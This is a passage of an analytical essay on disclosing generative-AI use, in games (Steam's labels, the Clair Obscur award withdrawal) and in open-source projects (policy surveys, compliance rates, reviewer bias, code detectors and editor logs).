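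Valve has stayed out of the argument about whether AI is good for games. Tom Giardino of its business team told Korean developers in October 2026 that Valve did not want to be "gatekeepers" of their tools. A label fits that position because it leaves the decision to the buyer. Players have asked for a filter that would hide labelled games. It would save them time, but answering yes would then hurt developers much more, and studios with very little to declare would have the strongest reason to answer no. Contributors to the Linux kernel left out their tags for much the same reason.

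### Clair Obscur: Expedition 33

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* is a role-playing game that Sandfall Interactive released in April 2025. Within days, players noticed a pillar covered in posters whose text and pictures looked AI-generated. Sandfall replaced the images with custom work within five days, according to GamesBeat, and its patch note called the removed art a "placeholder texture". Developers use placeholders until the final art is ready, and they sometimes forget to replace one.

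That summer the studio's co-founder François Meurisse told the Spanish newspaper El País that Sandfall had used some AI, but not much. PC Gamer notes that El País later changed the article to state that "there is no element made with generative AI in the game". In December the game won a record number of prizes at The Game Awards, the industry's biggest ceremony.

The Indie Game Awards, run by Six One Indie, named Sandfall's *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* Game of the Year and best debut on 18 December, but withdrew both prizes that weekend. Their eligibility rule, quoted by The A.V. Club, is that "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination". The organisers said Sandfall's representatives had agreed, when submitting the game, that they had used no generative AI in its development. On the day of the ceremony, the studio confirmed that it had used AI art in production.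 The prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

The corrected sentence in El País was about the game's contents, and it could be true, because the game may well have contained nothing made by a model after the April patch. The assurance to the organisers was about development, and it was false regardless of what remained in the game. A studio that thinks about AI use the way Steam does could easily give the organisers the wrong answer without meaning to deceive anyone.

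The decision was plainly right on the wording of the rule. The organisers had published the condition in advance, and Sandfall had accepted it. If they had waived the rule for the year's most celebrated game because the breach was small, it would have been only a rule of thumb, in Schauer's terms. People who bought the game in its first days saw the images, so they were not just an internal draft, and Sandfall would have had something to disclose at launch even under a rule like Steam's present one.

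The penalty still seems heavy. The posters were minor background details that had been removed months before the ceremony. If an award honours the finished work, they had no bearing on whether this was the best game. The organisers' rule does not account for how much AI was used, so a studio that forgot to replace a placeholder loses as much as one that generated all its art.

The rule is also too broad to apply evenly. "Developed using generative AI" covers a programmer who accepts a line of autocompletion or asks a chatbot about a crash. In the Game Developers Conference's 2025 survey, 52 percent of developers worked at companies that used generative AI tools. Read literally, the rule would exclude many of their games, but the organisers can only learn about such use from the studios. Clair Obscur lost its prizes because players found the posters and the studio then admitted using AI art,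 but players would have had no way to spot AI-written code.

The false assurance is the most convincing reason for the decision, and it doesn't depend on how bad AI art is. The organisers could have kept their strict stance and avoided some of the trouble by asking entrants to list every use of AI, including placeholders, and then deciding which uses mattered. *The Alters*, another 2025 game, used AI for placeholders and some of its subtitles. A list would have let the organisers treat the subtitles, which players read, more severely than a forgotten placeholder.

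Some people were also unhappy with the original result because they already disputed Clair Obscur's place in an awards show for independent games. As GamesRadar+ observed, the game had a publisher and a budget in the millions.

### A bug fix and a placeholder

Suppose the example patch fixes a bug in a game on Steam. The entries for the Indie Game Awards follow the rule's literal wording.

| Use of AI | Steam's 2024 wording | Steam's 2026 wording | Indie Game Awards |
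|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lines of program code | Disclose | Probably nothing to disclose | Ineligible |
| 120 lines of tests | Disclose, read literally | Nothing to disclose | Ineligible |
| Patch description | Unclear | Nothing, unless players read it | Ineligible |
| Placeholder image replaced before release | Disclose, read literally | Nothing, unless it appeared on the store page or in marketing | Ineligible |
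| Placeholder image replaced five days after release | Disclose | Disclose | Ineligible |

Under the 2024 wording, a 40-line fix could have added an AI label to a game that had none. Developers can't edit the survey once Valve has approved the game, so the contributor's studio would have had to write to Steam Support, summarise the change and identify the answer it affected. Few studios are likely to have done that for a bug fix.

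Under the present wording, the code would need a disclosure only if the fix added words, pictures or sounds that a model had made. It doesn't matter that the author rewrote 25 lines and left 15 of the agent's unchanged, or whether she understands them. The tests need no disclosure because they never leave the studio. The model-drafted description mattered least to most of the software projects, but it is the only other part that might need one here. If the studio posts it on Steam as the notes for an update, players will read text that a model wrote. It is unclear whether update notes count as "community assets or marketing materials", and a cautious studio could post the author's own notes instead.

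A placeholder image that an artist replaces before release never ships, so the 2026 form doesn't cover it. Studios may disclose it anyway. Crystal Dynamics put a notice on the store page of its *Tomb Raider* remake while describing the final content as human-made. One commentator argued in *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* that the studio didn't need the notice. After *Clair Obscur*, a studio has some reason to be careful, because it may not be able to promise that it found every placeholder.

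Customers can also see parts of a game before its release. Store pages often go up months earlier, with screenshots from an unfinished version, and many studios publish a demo as well. The form expressly covers the store page, so if the placeholder is visible in a screenshot there, the studio should disclose it or take a new screenshot.

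## What studies show about disclosure and detection

Steam's figures count only the games whose developers declare AI content, and research on open-source projects has a similar limit. Researchers can read the published rules and count the labels on patches, but they rarely see unlabelled AI use, so they know much more about what projects require than about how many contributors comply.

### What 281 policies require

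Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) carried out the largest of the recent surveys. They took the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories with at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026, and searched their contribution guidelines, AI policy files and instruction files for coding agents. They found AI rules for contributors in 245 repositories, about 12 percent, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Each of the three classified a third of the 281 policies by hand. Two of them also classified the same 30 policies separately and agreed on 90 percent of the labels.

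Of the 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it, so the well-known bans at Gentoo, NetBSD, Zig and OpenJDK are not typical. Of all the policies, 67.3 percent require a person to review, test or be able to explain the work, or something similar, and 43.4 percent make the contributor accountable for it. The policies are stricter about AI-written messages to other people, which 27.8 percent forbid and 13.9 percent permit. Among policies that threaten a response to careless AI work, the most common response is to close the pull request with little or no review, and the second most common is to ban the user.

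These are shares of policies, not of all projects. The researchers found no rule for nearly nine in ten of the popular repositories, and smaller projects are probably even less likely to have one.

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, wanted variety more than a representative sample. They combined 118 policies from an earlier survey by Hora and Robbes with 106 that volunteers had collected, leaving 209 projects after removing duplicates. They had Claude fill in a form for each policy, then checked every answer by hand because it had misjudged some projects' stances. They mainly studied why projects write these rules, and found reasons much like Nelson's for the Rust policy. Projects want to protect reviewers' time, keep a person accountable and leave newcomers a way to learn, and some also have legal or quality concerns.

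Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules of 67 projects as of February 2026, along with related announcements and discussions. They found 37 of the projects among the 800 most-starred repositories and the other 30 by following links from those, so their counts don't show how common each approach is. They sorted the projects into those that prohibit AI contributions, those that set boundaries on AI use and hold contributors responsible, and those that mostly restate their existing quality standards. Torvalds's view that only understanding matters is close to the last approach. When the two researchers who did the sorting disagreed, it was mostly over whether a project was regulating AI or regulating bad patches. LLVM's golden rule also blurs that distinction because it applies to both.

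Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised 51 percent. Only 31 of the 196 commits included a clear explanation of the change. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, seven changed the disclosure rules, and only three restricted AI use further. In the earlier survey, 78 percent of policies were permissive, so there is no sign of a general turn against AI, but the samples differ too much to show a turn towards it either.

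### Deciding what to disclose

Of the 281 policies, 48.8 percent require disclosure and 4.6 percent explicitly make it optional. The rest give no guidance on it. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" (an IDE is a programmer's editor with extra tools built in).

Most policies that specify where to disclose AI use choose the pull request description, and far fewer choose the commit message, the next most common place. The policies agree less on what to disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 separate requirements, of which 46 percent were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8 percent for the agent's name, 13 percent for the extent of use and 7.4 percent for the model version. A description can also cover the extent of use, so 13 percent probably understates interest in it.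 Still, projects ask for a product name two and a half times as often as they explicitly ask how much the product did, though the latter would be more useful to a reviewer.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, an earlier paper by Hora and Robbes (2026), notes that projects are vague about which AI use contributors must disclose. Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, asks for a note if AI generated "a significant portion" of the code. Hugo, another website generator, asks for one if AI generated "a substantial part", and Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, asks for one from people who used AI "meaningfully". The author of the example patch should disclose under all three policies, because an agent wrote the first version of everything. It is much less clear whether someone who wrote 100 lines and had an agent add ten should do so.

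The game engine Godot is unusual in defining "substantial" code. Whether code qualifies depends on its amount and complexity, the part of the engine it affects and the contributor's experience with the project, but Godot presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial. This lets contributors rely on the number for small fixes while maintainers keep their discretion over the rest.

Some projects ask contributors to choose from three levels of AI involvement. The table applies three such scales to the example patch.

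| Project | Levels, from most AI to least | Example patch |
|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw, an AI agent | Fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated, mostly human-written | "Mostly" for the program code, "fully" for the tests |
| kornia, a computer-vision library | AI-generated, AI-assisted, human-written | AI-generated if the tests count, otherwise AI-assisted |
| SHAP, which explains machine-learning predictions | Autonomous, assisted, advised | Assisted, if she directed the agent's work |

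SHAP and kornia use similar labels differently. SHAP's "assisted" covers code that Claude wrote under a person's direction, much of which kornia would label "AI-generated." Contributors also have to choose one label for a patch, even if AI played different roles in different parts of it. kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and sensibly promise not to sanction anyone who guesses wrong.

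### How many people comply

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, compared 11 quantum-computing projects with 8 mainstream scientific Python projects. They searched the text of pull requests from January to September 2026 for AI disclosures, after removing each project's template wording so that unanswered template questions would not count as disclosures. In the median mainstream project, 4.56 percent of pull requests had a disclosure, although all eight projects asked for one in their templates. In the median quantum project, 0.43 percent had one, and only three of the eleven projects asked.

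Those percentages are a lower bound on AI use, because a search finds only what people wrote down. The same team surveyed people who work with quantum software, and 715 of the 917 who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the tasks included reading papers and many respondents may never send a patch to these projects. Even so, at least 1 percent of the quantum projects' pull requests probably involved AI.

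A missing disclosure does not always break a rule. At the kernel, for example, maintainers had removed some of the tags. A high disclosure rate also does not show that contributors in general are open about using AI. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 had a disclosure, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 commits with disclosures.

Explicit mentions of generative AI use were rare in an earlier search. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports 1,292 of them, in 156 of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories.

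A device-design course at Cornell Tech comes closer to a controlled test because its rule, that students must disclose any AI use, stayed the same while the tools changed. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examined 203 of the students' repositories from 2022, 2023 and 2025. Among the active repositories, the share whose documentation named an AI tool rose from none in 2022 to 36 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2025. Only 42 percent in 2025 stated what a tool had contributed. The 66 percent may overstate disclosure, because the search counted any mention of a tool's name, and some students were building devices that contained a language model.

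Interviews with the 2023 class showed that every group used generative AI, and most used it more than they disclosed. Parreira and colleagues doubt that students were mainly trying to hide their use. Citation rules suit separate acts, such as copying a function from a website, but a student whose editor suggests code all day has no such act to report. By 2025 the course itself supplied instruction files for students' AI tools. Parreira and colleagues propose asking students to explain what they built and why, which amounts to an understanding test.

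### Labels that tools add and projects forbid

Tools add many disclosures by default, without a developer's decision. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI-generated". Of these, 29.5 percent explicitly credited AI. The rate was 80.5 percent for commits associated with Claude and 9.0 percent for those associated with Copilot. The gap is more likely due to the co-author trailer that many agents add by default than to a difference in users' honesty, since autocompletion normally leaves no such mark. Kraishan's sample can't show how common AI use is, because the search selected commits that mentioned it.

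Projects increasingly tell agents what to do about these trailers. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026. Of these, 26.3 percent had a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where agents look for standing instructions. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and sort them by subject. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4 percent prohibited crediting AI and 3.5 percent required it. Among files with rules on pull request descriptions, more required disclosure (5.7 percent) than prohibited it (1.9 percent).

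The census doesn't quite establish that maintainers want the information during review but not in the permanent history, as Kicinski did at the kernel, because the two sets of rules are mostly in different projects. The percentages are also approximate, since they rest on a smaller model's uncorrected classifications. In a check of 60 statements, Zarzycki's own reading of their subjects often differed from the models'.

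Since 74 percent of the instructions in these files give no reason, we can usually only guess why a project bans a trailer. One possible motive appears in the policy of Requests, a widely used Python library, which requires contributors to "remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". A co-author is normally someone who can answer questions about the code, so listing a model as one could suggest that the contributor is not fully responsible for it.

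Projects' disclosure rules conflict. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires an "Assisted-by:" trailer with the model's name and forbids "Co-authored-by:", while Apache Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts either. Someone who leaves an agent's default co-author trailer in place therefore follows Kafka's rule by accident and breaks RustPython's.

Commit trailers are limited evidence of AI use. Zarzycki points out that two projects with equal AI use will leave different traces if one forbids AI labels. Among projects with instruction files and at least one AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88 percent had a marker from Claude, so counts of AI-marked commits largely measure the use of one company's tools.

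### Why contributors stay silent

Developers have given several reasons for not disclosing AI use, and nobody appears to have measured how much each one matters. One is stigma, which came up in debates at Debian, Rust and the kernel, and in July 2026 among the developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler. One GHC developer, Angermann (2026), had described AI-assisted work as one of several "otherwise acceptable" ways of working. Another replied that its acceptability was the point under discussion. Angermann then asked whether disclosure was "no longer merely about provenance", since it would identify work made in a way that the project did not fully accept. The other developer had just complained about an "LLM-generated table" in one of Angermann's emails.

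Angermann's worry is reasonable. A label meant to guide a reviewer counts against the patch if the reviewer thinks AI use is wrong, and contributors usually can't know who will review their work. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, tries to reassure contributors by stating that "There is no penalty for using AI tools". But its maintainers reject pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use, so someone who used no AI but writes like a chatbot could have a patch rejected.

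Disclosing AI use brings stricter review at Rust and can do so at the kernel, which gives people a practical reason to stay silent even where nobody disapproves. A contributor who expects to pass as a careful programmer can save time by not disclosing, at little risk.

Vague triggers such as "significant" use let people decide that their own use doesn't count, so they can stay silent without feeling dishonest. Habit probably explains much of the remaining nondisclosure. People who have had autocompletion switched on for years don't think to mention it, and many newcomers never open the policy. Clearer wording or a question in the pull request form would help with these causes, but neither reduces the risk of answering honestly.

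### Whether disclosure changes the review

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated Python code that another engineer had supposedly written. All of them saw the same code, but those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, also discuss what appears to be the same experiment at a large Chinese technology company. They report that reviewers who did not use AI themselves marked authors down by almost half a standard deviation, while those who had adopted it imposed practically no penalty. Butler and colleagues then tested for the effect at Microsoft, where nearly everyone uses AI tools. In October and November 2025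 they showed 447 engineers the same four pieces of code, varying at random whether the commit message said that the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or very senior.

The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. But engineers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Almost all the participants (97.8 percent) used AI to write code at least occasionally.

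The result has some weaknesses as a guide to open source. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually comfortable with them. The researchers also didn't check whether participants noticed the label, so some may have missed it and been unaffected by it. Butler and colleagues expect the penalty to fade as AI use becomes normal. They also describe contrasting evidence from thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in tasks from analytics to creative writing. People in those experiments trusted someone less after she disclosed AI use, even for proofreading. The effect was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who favoured technology.

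For software projects, the most useful finding is probably the comparison between users and non-users of AI. A project whose reviewers mostly use AI can ask for disclosure with little risk to the contributors who answer. Where reviewers are divided, as at Rust or Debian, the risk depends on who reviews the patch.

Kraishan found that commits with explicit AI credit drew 23 percent more questions and 21 percent more comments than others, while the tone of the responses stayed neutral. The study was observational, so the credited commits may have been larger or more complicated. Extra scrutiny is also not always a penalty, since disclosure rules are meant to prompt questions.

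In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less and were more likely to withhold approval if doubts remained. They also valued a clear statement of who takes ownership of the code. The example patch's author might therefore do better with a sentence about what she rewrote and checked than with a tag alone.

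In practice, reviewers do not necessarily pay closer attention to code that is visibly AI-generated. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated pull requests on GitHub with human-written ones in the same repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People were more likely to give direct feedback on human-written work. Some of the unreviewed patches may have come from maintainers who were using agents on their own projects and saw no need for a second opinion.

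### What detectors catch

Maintainers who can't rely on disclosure might hope to identify AI-written code with detectors, which look for statistical differences between code written by models and code written by people. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector that uses two copies of a small code model, one tuned on files written by models and the other on files written by people. For each token in a file (a word or a fragment of one), the detector calculates which copy would have been more likely to produce it. A second program combines these results into a verdict on a line, a block of lines or the whole file.

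Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human files. It then caught an average of 48.4 percent of the files in which AI had a part. Under the same conditions, two detectors from 2025, DroidDetect and DetectCodeGPT, caught 36.1 percent and 0.4 percent. Results differed greatly between files generated entirely by AI and mixed ones. In the table, 100 is a perfect score for telling AI-involved files from human ones, and the second column gives the score for calling every file human.

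| What the model did | Calling every file human | DroidDetect (2025) | New detector (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a description | 33 | 83 | 86 |
| Finished a file that a person had begun | 39 | 44 | 61 |
| Refactored a person's file | 36 | 55 | 63 |
| Filled gaps inside a person's file | 40 | 42 | 50 |

Detectors work best on files that a model wrote from start to finish. When a model fills a gap in existing code, it picks up the names and layout of the code around it, and the detector has little text to judge. Xu and colleagues did not test model drafts that a person had rewritten, so their figures don't measure how a detector would treat the 25 rewritten lines of the example patch. There is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on those.

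Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, built a test from Python files in which human and AI lines alternate, as they do when a programmer works with an assistant. They tried two leading detectors. The better one, AIGCode Detector, scored 0.56 out of 1 at picking out individual lines and 0.48 at picking out larger chunks. It did no better than chance on Xu and colleagues' files, so a good result on one collection is weak evidence of a good result on another.

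False positives matter more to a maintainer than missed cases, because each one is a potential accusation. Xu and colleagues measured them by running their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had AI tools. It wrongly flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 percent of whole files, about 9 to 10 percent of blocks and 17.33 percent of lines. At the line-level rate, about 28 lines of a handwritten 160-line patch would be marked as AI-generated, and a reviewer could easily mistake those marks for evidence.

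The rate for whole files is much better, but a project that checked 10,000 hand-written files a year would still wrongly flag 55 to 81 of them. Checking whole files also works poorly for patches, because if a contributor changes 40 lines in a file of 1,000, the detector mostly analyzes code that other people wrote. Error rates also vary by programming language, and the worst was about ten times the average, so programmers who use less common languages face more false accusations.

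Some of these limits will persist as detectors improve. A few lines contain little evidence of who wrote them, and models change. Parreira and colleagues counted stock phrases typical of ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2025 developers had tuned models to avoid such phrases, so their absence was no longer evidence of human authorship. A detector's score is at most a reason to ask the contributor a question, and Rust's advice to reviewers not to play detective fits the evidence.

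### What a log kept by the editor could prove

A record made during the work would be better evidence than an analysis of the finished lines. An editor or an agent's harness can distinguish text it inserted from text the user typed. For the example patch, a log could show that the agent produced the first version of the code and tests, that the contributor later replaced 25 lines, and how many words in those lines came from autocompletion. Nobody recorded that word count, which would make both a line limit like the one in QEMU's proposal and an origin test like Rust's easier to apply.

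Some projects already ask for a rough record of AI contributions. SHAP's instruction file, for example, directs Claude to track its own contributions and assign each one a level. Claude is classifying its work rather than logging edits, so it can misjudge how much direction the user gave. Commit histories provide even less detail, since an agent may commit under the user's name.

A detailed log could prove that a tool inserted a passage, but not that a person composed the rest. Someone could read a chatbot's answer on her phone and type it in, and the log would record ordinary keystrokes. She could also do part of the work in another editor. If the log is a file on her own computer, she can change or delete it. The tool's maker could sign each entry to prevent later changes, but signatures can't guarantee that the log is complete.

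The log also wouldn't establish that the contributor understands the code, though two hours of editing suggests care. A record of which model produced a function wouldn't show whether the model had copied it from someone else's project, but maintainers could use the record to find the lines to compare with existing code.

Asking for logs would have drawbacks too. They would reveal abandoned attempts, prompts, working hours and sometimes an employer's private code. Few volunteers would share all that for a 40-line fix, and few maintainers would want to read it. The logs would be more useful to the contributor, who could show how her code had developed if a reviewer wrongly accused her, and could write her disclosure from them instead of from memory.
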